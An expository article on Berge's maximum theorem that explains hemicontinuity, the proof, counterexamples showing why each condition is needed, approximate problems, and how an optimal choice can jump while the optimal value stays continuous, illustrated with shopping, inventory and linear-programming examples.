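# Berge's maximum theorem and the stability of optimal choices under perturbed objectives

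## What does Berge's maximum theorem say?

Berge's maximum theorem is a result in mathematical analysis about optimisation problems that depend on a parameter. It gives conditions under which a small change in the parameter changes the best attainable value only slightly, and every option that is best after the change is close to one that was best before. The French mathematician Claude Berge published it in 1959. Economists use it to study how demand responds to prices, and control theorists use it to study how the best achievable reward depends on the state of a system.

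People who optimise seldom have the problem exactly right. In *Berge's maximum theorem is overpowered (and weak)*, Kraemer describes the usual case, where the limits in the constraints come from an experiment or an earlier estimate and are probably close to the true values, but carry error bars. How far can one trust the computed maximum, or the option that attains it? The same question arises when someone maximises a function slightly different from the one they meant.

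### A shopper and a change in prices

A shopper has 60 euros to spend on bread at 2 euros a loaf and cheese at 3 euros a piece. She rates a basket by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of pieces, and the shop sells fractions of both. Her best plan is to spend half the money on each good, which buys 15 loaves and 10 pieces and scores 150. If the price of bread rises to 2.10 euros, half the money buys about 14.29 loaves, she still buys 10 pieces of cheese, and the score falls to about 142.9.

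The shopper's satisfaction and basket both changed only a little. In *Theorem of the Maximum and Envelope Theorem*, a set of lecture notes for economists, Beker asks separately whether a small change in the parameters leads to a small change in the value of the optimum, and whether it leads to a small change in the solution. For this shopper the answer to both is yes, but in general the answers can differ, which is why the theorem has two conclusions of unequal strength.

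Some vocabulary will serve for every later problem. The *objective* is the function that scores each option and that the chooser maximises, here loaves times pieces. The *parameter*, written θ, is whatever can vary in the problem, here the two prices and the 60 euros. The *option set* Φ(θ) contains the options available at a given parameter. For the shopper it is what economists call the budget set, which Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, define as all the possible bundles whose total cost does not exceed the consumer's wealth. Writing f(x, θ) for the score of option x at parameter θ, the *optimal value* is the highest attainable score,

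v(θ) = max { f(x, θ) : x in Φ(θ) },

and the *argmax set* contains every option that attains it,

S(θ) = { x in Φ(θ) : f(x, θ) = v(θ) }.

At the old prices, v(θ) is 150 and S(θ) contains a single basket. S(θ) would contain several baskets, or even infinitely many, if they tied as the shopper's favorite.

Prices change which baskets this shopper can afford, but not how she scores them. In other problems, the options stay fixed while a weight in the objective changes. The theorem covers either change, or both at once.

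### Compactness and continuity

Compactness is a condition on the option set at a single parameter value. For sets of numbers or vectors, *compact* means closed (the set includes its own boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). The interval [0, 1] is compact. The interval [0, 1) is not, because it contains points arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself. The half-line [0, ∞) is closed but not compact, because it is unbounded. In more general spaces, a set is compact if every open cover has a finite subcover, meaning that whenever a family of open sets covers the set, finitely many of them also cover it.

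Compactness matters because, by a theorem of Weierstrass, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set always attains a maximum. The shopper's budget set is compact as long as every price is positive. If bread were free, the set would include unlimited amounts of bread, so it would not be compact.

The objective has to be *jointly continuous*. If a sequence of options approaches x while a sequence of parameters approaches θ, the scores must approach f(x, θ). If the score is pictured as the height of a landscape, with options along one axis and parameters along the other, joint continuity means that the landscape has no cliffs, even along paths where the option and the parameter change together.

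The option set also changes with the parameter, and it can fail to change continuously in two ways. Mathematicians therefore split continuity for such sets into two conditions.

Φ is *upper hemicontinuous* at θ₀ if every open set that contains all of Φ(θ₀) also contains all of Φ(θ) for every θ close enough to θ₀. This means that a small change in the parameter adds no members far from the old set. Torres (2014) gives a simple example where this fails in *The Theorem of the Maximum*. The option set is the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 at every parameter except θ = 1/2, where it is the single point 1/2. Any move away from θ = 1/2, however small, makes the option 0.7 available, although the only old option was 0.2 away from it.

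Φ is *lower hemicontinuous* at θ₀ if every open set that overlaps Φ(θ₀) also overlaps Φ(θ) for every θ close enough to θ₀. After a small change in θ, every member of the old set still has a member of the new set near it. This fails at θ = 1/2 if Φ(θ) is [1/4, 3/4] for every θ except 1/2, where it is [0, 1]. Any small move away from 1/2 removes the option 0, and the nearest remaining option is 1/4 away.

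Torres calls the first failure an implosion and the second an explosion. These names describe how the set changes when θ reaches 1/2. When θ moves away from 1/2, the effects are reversed, so an implosion suddenly adds options to the set and an explosion removes them. This second direction is the useful one for studying perturbations, because we start with a given problem and ask how a small change affects it.

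An option set is *continuous* if it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. A set that never changes is continuous. If the set always contains exactly one point, upper and lower hemicontinuity are each equivalent to ordinary continuity of a function (Salas, 2025, *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*).

The shopper's budget set passes both tests. Her old basket of 15 loaves and 10 pieces costs 61.50 euros after the price rise, so she can no longer buy it, but she can buy one with slightly less bread. Barten and Böhm add the *minimal wealth condition*, which requires her wealth to exceed the cost of the cheapest possible bundle. It excludes cases like a penniless shopper in a shop where bread is free. She can take five loaves, but if bread costs even a cent a loaf, she can take none, so she can no longer get anything close to five.

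Terminology varies between books, and some of the differences matter. Many authors write "semicontinuous" where others write "hemicontinuous". Wilkins (2018), in *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem*, explains that Berge built compactness into the upper version, while the economist Gérard Debreu used a test on limits: if θₙ approaches θ, and options xₙ in Φ(θₙ) approach x, then x must belong to Φ(θ). Debreu's test agrees with the definition above when all options lie in one fixed compact set. Otherwise, Φ can pass his test but fail the definition. For example, let Φ(θ) contain the two points 0 and 1/θ for positive θ, and only 0 at θ = 0. This Φ passes because the points 1/θ grow without bound as θ approaches zero, so they have no limit that could violate the test. It fails the definition because a tiny increase in θ from zero adds an option very far from 0.

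### The theorem

Let the options and the parameters each come from a metric space, that is, a set with a notion of distance.

Suppose the objective f(x, θ) is jointly continuous, and the option set Φ(θ) is nonempty and compact for every θ and continuous in θ. Then the optimal value v(θ) is continuous in θ. The argmax set S(θ) is nonempty and compact for every θ, and upper hemicontinuous in θ.

In terms of distances, the theorem guarantees that for any parameter θ₀ and tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that, for every θ within δ of θ₀, the optimal value v(θ) is within ε of v(θ₀), and every option in S(θ) is within ε of some option in S(θ₀). So anyone who solves a slightly wrong problem gets nearly the right optimal value, and the option they find is close to some option that is best in the right problem, though the theorem doesn't determine which one.

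*Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a version of the theorem in which the two halves of continuity have separate effects. If the objective is continuous and the option set is compact and upper hemicontinuous, then the argmax set is nonempty and compact, and the optimal value cannot jump upwards when the parameter moves. If the option set is also lower hemicontinuous, the value cannot jump downwards either, and the argmax set is upper hemicontinuous. Intuitively, the optimal value can jump up only if good options suddenly appear, and down only if good options suddenly vanish. According to Wilkins, Berge's proof also bounds the value from above and from below in separate steps.

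Berge's theorem also covers minimisation, since minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative. Kraemer points out that the same hypotheses therefore force the worst attainable value to vary continuously too, although a firm that maximises profit does not care whether its worst possible loss varies continuously, or is even finite. The conditions are sufficient, but they are stronger than necessary for someone who only wants the maximum.

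### The nearest point of an interval

Choosing the point of [0, 1] nearest to a given number θ is a simple best case for the theorem. The option set is [0, 1] for every θ, so it is compact and depends continuously on θ. The objective is minus the squared distance, f(x, θ) = −(x − θ)², which is jointly continuous in x and θ.

| θ | Best choice | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
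| 1.2 | 1 | −0.04 |

When θ is between 0.5 and 1, the optimal choice equals θ and the optimal value stays at zero. When θ exceeds 1, the choice stays at 1, the end of the interval, and the value declines as −(θ − 1)². The graph of the choice has a corner at θ = 1 but no gap, so the choice is still continuous there.

The choice moves continuously here because there is always exactly one best point. If two different points of the interval were equally near to θ, their midpoint would also be in the interval and would be nearer. When S(θ) always has a single member, upper hemicontinuity is the same as ordinary continuity. Barten and Böhm use the same reasoning for consumers. If preferences are strictly convex, so that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either, the consumer has exactly one best bundle, and demand is a continuous function of prices and wealth wherever the budget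 set is compact and the minimal wealth condition holds. This applies to the bread-and-cheese shopper at any positive prices and wealth.

### History

Border (2010), in *Continuity of correspondences*, traces the two halves of continuity for set-valued functions to 1932 papers by Kuratowski and Bouligand. Berge came to them from game theory, the subject of his 1953 doctoral thesis in Paris and a 1957 book. He published the theorem in *Espaces topologiques* (Berge, 1959), and E. M. Patterson's English translation appeared in 1963. In the preface, Berge complained that most topology textbooks ignored problems from probability, statistics, linear programming, cybernetics and economics, and offered a systematic treatment of set-valued functions as a remedy.

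Wilkins noticed that the theorem, as originally printed, has an objective that depends only on the option. The assumption that the objective is continuous in the option and the parameter together appears only in the first sentence of the proof. Read literally, the printed statement would cover a change in the shopper's budget but not a change in her tastes, which is the kind of change that matters when the objective itself is slightly wrong.

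For some time, economists had needed a result like this to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes the method, which starts with a guessed price for every good, computes supply and demand at those prices, then raises the prices of goods in excess demand and lowers the prices of goods in excess supply. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning a list of prices that it leaves unchanged.

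Fixed-point theorems require continuity, in this case of people's best choices. A consumer may find several baskets equally good, so demand can be a set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem (1941) covers this case. It applies to a rule that assigns to each point in a nonempty, compact, convex region of Euclidean space a nonempty convex subset of that region. If the rule is upper hemicontinuous, some point belongs to its own assigned set. Debreu (1975) called the theorem "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics". The maximum theorem provides conditions under which the set of best choices is never empty and is upper hemicontinuous, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Convexity needs a separate assumption, usually about preferences.

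Debreu had argued this way before Berge's book came out. In *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, Dasgupta and Maskin discuss his 1952 paper on games in which one player's moves can restrict another's options. They give the example of a supermarket shopper, whose affordable baskets depend on the wage her employer pays and on prices that everyone's buying and selling helps to set. Debreu's new step was to use lower hemicontinuity of the available options to show that the set of best responses is upper hemicontinuous. In 1954 Arrow and Debreu used the result to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists. In his 1959 book, *Theory of Value*, Debreu includes the maximum theorem for options in a compact subset of ordinary space, and interprets θ as an agent's environment, Φ(θ) as the actions available in that environment, and f as the agent's gain.

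*Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) still uses the theorem this way, to show that excess demand is upper hemicontinuous. In Kraemer's account of control theory, the parameter becomes the state of a system, the options become the actions available in that state, and the objective becomes the reward. Conditions of the same type support planning over time. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) imposes continuity and compactness on the feasible consumption levels so that one can compute each period's optimal value from the next period's.

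### No continuous choice and no rate

Under the theorem's conditions, the choice can still jump when the objective changes slightly. Upper hemicontinuity ensures that after a small enough change, every best option is close to one of the old ones, but some old best options may no longer be best. A chooser who had picked one of those may have to switch to a distant option. In Beker's example, the options are the numbers in [−1, 1] and the score is θx², so the best choice is 0 when θ is negative and either −1 or 1 when θ is positive.

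The theorem also doesn't bound how quickly the optimal value changes with θ. For each tolerance ε it guarantees that some δ exists, but δ may be extremely small. For example, the score x√|θ| with options x in [0, 1] satisfies every hypothesis. The best choice is x = 1 for every θ other than zero, and the optimal value is √|θ|. Moving θ from 0 to 0.0001 raises the optimal value by 0.01, a hundred times the change in θ. With a tenth root in place of the square root, moving θ from 0 to one ten-billionth raises the optimal value by 0.1. Getting a rate requires a quantitative assumption about the objective, such as a cap on how much any option's score can change per unit of θ.

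## Why is each condition needed?

Berge's theorem assumes that the objective is jointly continuous and that the option set is nonempty, compact, and both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Dropping any one of these assumptions breaks at least one of the proof's three steps, and in each case a simple example shows that the conclusion can fail.

### The proof

Let θ₀ be a parameter and ε > 0 a small tolerance. The first step shows that the optimal value cannot suddenly fall. Let x₀ be a best option at θ₀, so it scores v(θ₀). By joint continuity, every option close enough to x₀ scores more than v(θ₀) − ε at every parameter close enough to θ₀. By lower hemicontinuity, at least one of these options is available whenever θ is close enough to θ₀. The optimal value at θ is therefore more than v(θ₀) − ε.

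For example, when the price of bread rises to 2.10 euros, the shopper can still buy 15 loaves if she cuts her cheese from 10 pieces to 9.5. That basket scores 142.5, so the new optimal value is at least 142.5.

This step does not need compactness. If there is no best option, we can take v(θ₀) to be the supremum of the available scores (the smallest number that none of them exceeds) and x₀ to be an option that scores within ε of it. The same argument then shows that the value falls by less than 2ε. Salas extends the argument to problems where the supremum is infinite.

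The second step shows that the optimal value cannot suddenly rise. This is harder than showing it cannot suddenly fall, which takes only one good option, because every available option must score low, including any that have only just become available. At θ₀, each available option x scores at most v(θ₀). By joint continuity, x has a neighbourhood and a margin δₓ > 0 such that every option in the neighbourhood scores less than v(θ₀) + ε when θ is within δₓ of θ₀. But the margin depends on x, and with infinitely many options the margins could get arbitrarily small, so that no single margin would work for all of them.

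Compactness solves this problem because finitely many of the neighbourhoods already cover Φ(θ₀), and the smallest of finitely many positive margins is still positive. The union of these neighbourhoods is an open set containing Φ(θ₀), so by upper hemicontinuity it also contains all of Φ(θ) when θ is close enough to θ₀. Every option available at θ therefore scores less than v(θ₀) + ε. Kraemer uses the same argument to show that the whole set of attainable scores varies continuously, which is why the hypotheses also control the worst attainable score.

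The third step concerns best options xₙ at parameters θₙ that approach θ₀. By upper hemicontinuity, the distance from xₙ to the set Φ(θ₀) shrinks to zero. Since Φ(θ₀) is compact, some subsequence of the xₙ converges to an option x in Φ(θ₀). Along this subsequence, the score f(xₙ, θₙ) approaches f(x, θ₀) by joint continuity. But f(xₙ, θₙ) is the optimal value v(θₙ), so by the first step the limit f(x, θ₀) is at least v(θ₀). Therefore x is a best option at θ₀.

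It follows that the argmax set is upper hemicontinuous. If it were not, there would be parameters approaching θ₀, each with a best option at least some fixed distance from S(θ₀). But a subsequence of those options would converge to a member of S(θ₀), a contradiction. S(θ₀) is nonempty by Weierstrass's theorem and compact because it is a closed subset of the compact set Φ(θ₀).

The third step depends on the first, which requires lower hemicontinuity. If the old best option could disappear without leaving a close substitute, the new best options could converge to a worse one.

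### Problems with no best option

Let f(x) = x on the option set [0, 1), which is bounded but not closed. Scores get arbitrarily close to 1, but there is no best option, because for any option x, the midpoint between x and 1 is also available and scores higher.

Adding the option 1 makes the set compact, but the maximum can still fail to exist if the objective is discontinuous. Let f(x) = x for x below 1, and f(1) = 0. Every option x below 1 scores less than the midpoint between x and 1, and the option 1 ties with 0 for the lowest score.

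Whether a maximum exists can depend on the direction of the jump. If f(1) were 5, the objective would still be discontinuous, but 1 would be the best option. An objective is *upper semicontinuous* if, whenever options approach x, the limit of their scores is never higher than the score of x. On a nonempty compact set, upper semicontinuity guarantees a maximum.

*Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Gupta, 2025) uses this fact to study choices that affect the probabilities of outcomes. In one example, a worker's wage is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if her effort is below 1, and is certain to be 1 if her effort is at least 1. Suppose she can choose any effort from 0 to 2, and each unit costs her 0.25. Then her best effort is exactly 1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.75. In another of Gupta's examples, the good outcome is certain only when the choice is strictly greater than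 1. Under that rule, an effort of exactly 1 gives the worker an expected payoff of only 0.25. An effort slightly above 1 gives her almost 0.75, but a smaller effort that is still above 1 always gives her slightly more, so she has no best effort.

### Continuity in the option and the parameter together

Suppose the options are the numbers in [0, 1], the parameter θ is between 0 and 1, and the objective is

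f(x, θ) = xθ / (x² + θ²),

with f(0, 0) = 0. This objective is continuous in each variable separately. If the option stays fixed, its score varies continuously with θ, and if θ stays fixed, the score varies continuously with the option. But the optimal value jumps at θ = 0.

| θ | Score of the option x = 0.1 | Best option | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
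| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | every option | 0 |

No score exceeds 1/2, because (x − θ)² is never negative and so 2xθ is at most x² + θ². For positive θ, the option x = θ scores exactly 1/2. As θ shrinks, the score of every fixed option goes to zero, but the best option shrinks along with θ and still scores 1/2. The second step of the proof fails at the option 0, because every neighbourhood and margin, however small, include cases where x = θ, which score 1/2.

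Removing the option 0 leaves the option set (0, 1], which is not compact. The objective is now jointly continuous, because its only discontinuity was at x = 0 and θ = 0, and the option set is continuous because it never changes. But the optimal value still jumps from 0 to 1/2 as soon as θ is positive. To keep the score of an option x below ε, θ must stay below about εx, and this margin shrinks to zero as x does. For each option, some margin works on a whole neighbourhood, but no finite number of these neighbourhoods covers (0, 1], so no single positive margin works for every option.

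In both versions the value jumps up when θ moves away from zero, and it could not have jumped down. *Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer, 2021) considers option sets that do not change near θ₀. There, separate continuity is enough to prevent a sudden fall, because the old best option is still available and its score has hardly changed. Joint continuity and compactness are needed to prevent a sudden rise.

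### Options that suddenly appear or vanish

Now let the objective be f(x) = x at every parameter, so that only the option set changes. Salas uses a pair of option sets like these to show that neither half of continuity implies the other:

| Option set at θ = 0 | Option set at θ > 0 | Condition that fails | Optimal value as θ leaves 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | [0, 1] | upper hemicontinuity | leaps from 0 to 1 |
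| [0, 1] | {0} | lower hemicontinuity | drops from 1 to 0 |

In the first row, new options appear far from the only old one, as might happen when an agent discovers something new it can do. In the second row, the limit of the best choices is also not a best choice. The best option is 0 for every positive θ, so the limit is 0, but the best option at θ = 0 is 1. The third step of the proof fails here because lower hemicontinuity does not hold.

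The second row can come from a constraint that looks harmless. For θ ≥ 0, let the options be the numbers x in [0, 1] that satisfy θx ≤ 0. At θ = 0 every x qualifies, but for any positive θ only x = 0 does. This is the penniless shopper's budget again, where θ is the price of bread and the shop has only one loaf.

Salas shows that upper hemicontinuity is usually the easier half of continuity to check. Suppose the options are the points x in a fixed compact region that satisfy constraints g(x, θ) ≤ 0, where each g is continuous. Then the option set is upper hemicontinuous, because a limit of points that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. It need not be lower hemicontinuous. For example, on the region [−1, 1], the constraint θx ≤ 0 allows every x when θ = 0 but rules out all positive x as soon as θ > 0.

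In an example from Salas, the options are pairs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ sin θ ≤ x₂ cos θ. For small positive θ, these form a thin triangle in which x₁ is never above 0. At θ = 0, the last constraint becomes 0 ≤ x₂, which puts no limit on x₁, so the pair (5, 0) is available even though it isn't for any small positive θ. Adding the constraint x₁ ≤ 5 keeps all the options in a bounded region, but (5, 0) is still available only at θ = 0 and not for small positive θ.

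Salas also proves that lower hemicontinuity holds if every constraint is linear in the option and the parameter together and, for every parameter value, some option satisfies all the constraints. The constraint x ≤ θ is linear in this way, but θx ≤ 0 is not, because it multiplies the option by the parameter. A change in a shopper's wealth is therefore easier to handle than a change in prices, which multiply the quantities she buys.

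### The conditions are sufficient, not necessary

A problem can violate Berge's conditions and still have a continuous optimal value. In an example from Feinberg and colleagues, restated here as a maximisation, the objective is θx for θ between 0 and 1. The only option at θ = 0 is x = 1, but for positive θ the option set is [0, 1]. Upper hemicontinuity fails at θ = 0 because options far from 1 become available as soon as θ is positive. But x = 1 is always a best option, so the optimal value is θ, which is continuous.

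The objective can be discontinuous too. Feinberg and colleagues study a business that manages its stock and pays a fixed fee for every delivery, so its costs jump as soon as it orders anything. Suppose a shop needs 10 units and has room for only 10. Each unit costs 1 euro, each missing unit loses the shop 3 euros, and a delivery costs 6 euros. If the shop is short by d units, its cost is 3d if it orders nothing and 6 + d if it orders all d units. A smaller order is never better than a full one, since the delivery fee is the same and each extra unit saves more than it costs. The lowest possible cost is therefore the smaller of 3d and 6 + d. This varies continuously with the stock, even at d = 3, where the cheaper plan changes, because both plans cost 9 euros there. The jump in costs doesn't make the lowest cost jump, because the shop can always order nothing and avoid the fee.

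Feinberg and colleagues also find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. In terms of maximisation, the optimal value is continuous at θ₀, and some option attains it there, exactly when the following two conditions hold:

- For every option x in Φ(θ₀) and every ε > 0, if θ is close enough to θ₀ then some option in Φ(θ) scores more than f(x, θ₀) − ε.
- There is an option x* in Φ(θ₀) such that, for every ε > 0, if θ is close enough to θ₀ then every option in Φ(θ) scores less than f(x*, θ₀) + ε.

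The first condition, due to Tian and Zhou, is weaker than lower hemicontinuity with a continuous objective, because the option that replaces x can be anywhere as long as it scores well enough. Both conditions restrict the scores of options rather than their locations, so they allow new options that are far away but useless. However, they nearly restate the conclusion, and checking them can take almost as much work as finding the optimal value. Berge's conditions are stricter, but one can check the objective and the option set separately.

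Feinberg and colleagues report that no general necessary and sufficient conditions are known for the argmax set to be compact and upper hemicontinuous. Compact option sets are not necessary for either property, because Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013) prove both in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* under a weaker compactness condition that also involves the scores.

### When the objective and the option set are both approximate

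So far, the right problem and the slightly wrong one have belonged to a single family with a parameter θ. In practice, one might have a sequence of improving approximations, each with its own errors in both the scores and the options. Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026) study this case in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, and mention errors from forecasts, measurements, rounding and the modelling itself.

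Let fₖ and Φₖ be the k-th approximations to the true objective f and option set Φ. Each approximate problem has an optimal value vₖ(θ) and an argmax set Sₖ(θ). Whether these approach the true optimal value and argmax set depends on the sense in which fₖ and Φₖ converge to f and Φ.

The objectives *converge continuously* if fₖ(xₖ, θₖ) approaches f(x, θ) whenever xₖ approaches x and θₖ approaches θ. The option sets *converge continuously* if two conditions hold whenever θₖ approaches θ. First, every option in Φ(θ) is the limit of a sequence of options xₖ in Φₖ(θₖ). Second, if options from infinitely many of the sets Φₖ(θₖ) converge to a point x, then x is in Φ(θ). The first condition corresponds to lower hemicontinuity, and the second to Debreu's version of upper hemicontinuity, which is stated in terms of limits.

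If the objectives and the option sets converge continuously, then any limit of best choices from the approximate problems is a best choice in the true problem. Suppose also that, whenever θₖ approaches θ, the sets Φₖ(θₖ) all lie in one bounded region from some k onwards. Then vₖ(θₖ) approaches v(θ). If the approximate option sets are also nonempty and closed, and the approximate objectives are upper semicontinuous in the option, then some sequence of best choices from the approximate problems converges, so the true problem has a best choice.

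Berge's theorem can handle many of these cases if we treat 1/k as a second parameter that equals 0 in the true problem. But Cotrina and colleagues do not require the approximate objectives fₖ to be continuous. For example, let f be continuous, and let fₖ differ from f by at most 1/k on every option at every parameter. Then fₖ converges continuously to f, even if the errors make fₖ discontinuous.

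The true objective must be continuous. Cotrina and colleagues show this with an example on [0, 1] where every rational number scores 1 and every irrational number scores 0, so the best choices are the rational numbers. Even if every approximation fₖ equals f, a sequence of rational numbers can converge to an irrational one, such as 0.7071… (half the square root of 2), which has the worst score.

In a similar example, the option set is discontinuous. Every option scores 1, and the only option is 0 when θ is rational and 1 when θ is irrational. The optimal value is always 1, but as rational parameters approach an irrational one, the best choice stays at 0, which is unavailable at the limit.

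The approximate option sets must also not leave out anything important. Suppose f(x) = x and the true option set is [0, 2], but every approximation is [0, 1]. Then the approximate optimal value is always 1, while the true optimal value is 2.

Convergence of the option sets at each fixed parameter is not enough. In another of their examples, again with f(x) = x, the parameter θ is between 0 and 1, and the k-th option set is [0, 1] except in a narrow range just below θ = 1. There, its upper end rises to 2 at θ = 1 − 1/(2k) and then returns to 1. This peak is at θ = 0.95 for k = 10 and at θ = 0.995 for k = 100. At any fixed θ, the option set is [0, 1] once k is large enough, so the option sets converge to [0, 1], where the optimal value is 1. But if the parameter changes with k to stay at the peak, the optimal value is always 2.

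*Graphical convergence* instead means that the regions formed by all pairs (θ, x), with x available at θ, converge. In this example, the narrow peak then affects the limit, where the option set is [0, 2] at θ = 1 and [0, 1] everywhere else. Cotrina and colleagues prove a weaker result for objectives that converge continuously and option sets that converge graphically and stay bounded near each parameter. The approximate optimal values cannot converge to anything higher than the true one. For every θ, at least one sequence of parameters θₖ also approaches θ such that the optimal values along it converge to v(θ) and every limit of best choices is a best choice at θ.

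Other sequences can give the wrong answer. In the example with the peak, the optimal value at θ = 1 is now 2. A sequence that follows the peak gives this value, but the parameters θₖ = 1 − 1/k stay just outside the peak. The best choice is 1 at every θₖ but 2 at θ = 1.

Even with continuous convergence, the best choices in the approximate problems may never come close to some of the true best choices. Cotrina and colleagues give an objective that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and then rises again with slope 1. On the true option set [0, 3], the best choices are 1 and 3. If each approximate option set is slightly too large, say [0, 3 + 1/k], its only best choice is 3 + 1/k. These choices converge to 3, and none of them is near 1.

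Cotrina and colleagues apply their theorem to planning over a fixed number of periods, where the rewards and the feasible plans are approximate. If the approximations converge continuously, any limit of optimal plans is optimal in the true problem. They prove a similar result for games in which one player's moves can restrict another's options, as in Debreu's 1952 paper. Any limit of equilibria of the approximate games is an equilibrium of the true game, but the true game can have other equilibria that those of the approximate games never come close to.

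## Why can the best choice jump when the best value does not?

Suppose the options are the numbers x in [−1, 1] and the score is θx. When θ is positive the best choice is 1, and when θ is negative it is −1. When θ is zero every option scores 0, so all of them are best. The best value is |θ| in every case.

| θ | Best options | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −0.001 | −1 | 0.001 |
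| 0 | all of [−1, 1] | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Moving θ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes no option's score by more than 0.002, and the optimal value is 0.001 at both values of θ. But the best choice moves from one end of the option set to the other. All of Berge's conditions hold here, since the score is jointly continuous and the option set is compact and does not depend on θ.

### What happens at a tie

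The options 1 and −1 score θ and −θ. As θ varies, these scores trace two straight lines that cross at θ = 0, and the optimal value is the height of the higher line. The lines have the same height at the crossing, so the optimal value does not jump there, but the best choice jumps between −1 and 1, a distance of 2. Although the two options have equal scores at θ = 0 when the score is θx, their scores under a different objective might be very different.

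The graph of the value has a corner at θ = 0, where its slope changes from −1 to 1. These slopes equal the best choices, because raising θ by a small amount changes the score of option x by x times that amount. *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization* (2009) shows more generally that, for linear objectives on a compact convex set, the optimal value is differentiable for almost every choice of weights, and its gradient is the unique best option. A jump in the choice therefore appears as a corner in the value.

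The argmax set S(0) is the whole interval, but for any nonzero θ the set contains only one endpoint. Upper hemicontinuity allows this change because both endpoints already belonged to S(0). Berge's theorem does not guarantee that the argmax set is also lower hemicontinuous, which would rule the change out. The option 0.3 is best at θ = 0, so lower hemicontinuity would require some option near 0.3 to remain best after a small change in θ, but for positive θ the only best option is 0.7 away.

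An option that is optimal in the limit can be among the worst under every objective leading up to it. Cotrina and colleagues take an objective on [0, 3] that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, stays at 1 until x = 2, and falls back to 0 at x = 3. They divide it by k and let k grow. For every k, the best options are in [1, 2], and 0 and 3 score lowest. In the limit every option scores zero, so all of them are optimal, including 0 and 3.

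### No tie-breaking rule removes the jump

No choice among the tied options can remove the jump. Any rule that always picks a best option must pick −1 for negative θ and 1 for positive θ. It can choose only at θ = 0, and whatever it picks there is at least 1 away from either −1 or 1. Picking the midpoint replaces one jump of length 2 with two jumps of length 1. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape the behaviour of language models, similarly points out that upper hemicontinuity of an agent's set of best actions does not guarantee that a rule for selecting one of them is continuous.

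A jump in one person's choice can leave someone else with no best choice. In an example from Salas, a leader picks a number x to minimise |x| + y, and a follower then picks y in [0, 1] to maximise xy. The follower picks 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x is zero. If the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, the leader picks x = 0, which makes |x| + y equal to 0. If the follower settles them against the leader, x = 0 makes the sum 1, while a slightly negative x makes it only |x|. The leader then wants a negative x as close to zero as possible, but there is always a closer one.

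### Prices, budgets and corners

The bread-and-cheese shopper never faces a tie, because she prefers a mixture of the two goods. Suppose instead that she scores a basket at 2 points per loaf and 3 points per piece of cheese. If a loaf costs 2 euros and a piece of cheese costs 3, every basket that uses up her 60 euros scores 60. If bread becomes a cent more expensive, she buys 20 pieces of cheese and no bread, which still scores 60. If it becomes a cent cheaper, she buys about 30 loaves and no cheese, which scores about 60.3.

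A change in her wealth has no such effect. With 61 euros, all the baskets that cost 61 euros tie, and each old favourite has a new favourite close to it. Salas proves more generally that the argmax set is also lower hemicontinuous if the objective is linear with fixed weights, the parameter only shifts linear constraints without tilting them, and the options and parameters together form a compact set.

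Tilting the objective of a linear problem can make the best choice jump. In *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) have in mind a planner who decides how much solar and battery capacity to install on a small electricity grid while the price of outside electricity varies. They illustrate the jump with a simpler problem, minimising (2 + λ)x₁ + (1 − 2λ)x₂ over a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0) and (3, 1). At λ = −7.1 the minimum is −0.1, at (3, 1). At λ = −7 it is 0, along the whole edge between the two corners. Just above −7, only (0, 0) is optimal. So x₁ drops from 3 to 0 while the minimum barely changes.

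When the objective is not linear, shifting the options can also break a tie. *Stability of the optimal values under small perturbations of the constraint set* (2019) has an example of a function on the interval [0, π] that is lowest at both ends. Sliding the interval to the left by any small amount removes π and leaves 0 as the only minimiser.

### When the choice is continuous

The choice of the nearest point in an interval was continuous because every parameter had a unique best option. A unique best option at θ₀ is enough to prevent a jump there, even if options tie at other parameters.

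A common way to guarantee uniqueness is to assume that the objective is *strictly quasiconcave*, meaning that any point strictly between two different options scores higher than the worse of the two. If the option set is also convex, no two options can tie for best, by the same midpoint argument as for the nearest point. Every strictly concave objective is strictly quasiconcave. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) uses strict concavity to guarantee uniqueness and, together with Berge's theorem, to show that the maximiser is a continuous function of the parameter.

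This argument requires a convex option set. The function −(x − θ)² is strictly concave in x, but if the only options are −1 and 1, they tie at θ = 0 and the best choice jumps from one to the other.

Subtracting a quadratic term from the running example makes it strictly concave. Let the score be

θx − (c/2)x²,

where c is a positive constant. The slope of this score at x is θ − cx, which is zero at x = θ/c. That is the best choice when |θ| is at most c, and its score is θ²/(2c). For larger |θ| the best choice is the end of the interval on the same side as θ. The choice is now continuous, but its speed depends on c:

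| c | Best choice at θ = −0.001 | Best choice at θ = 0.001 | Optimal value at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
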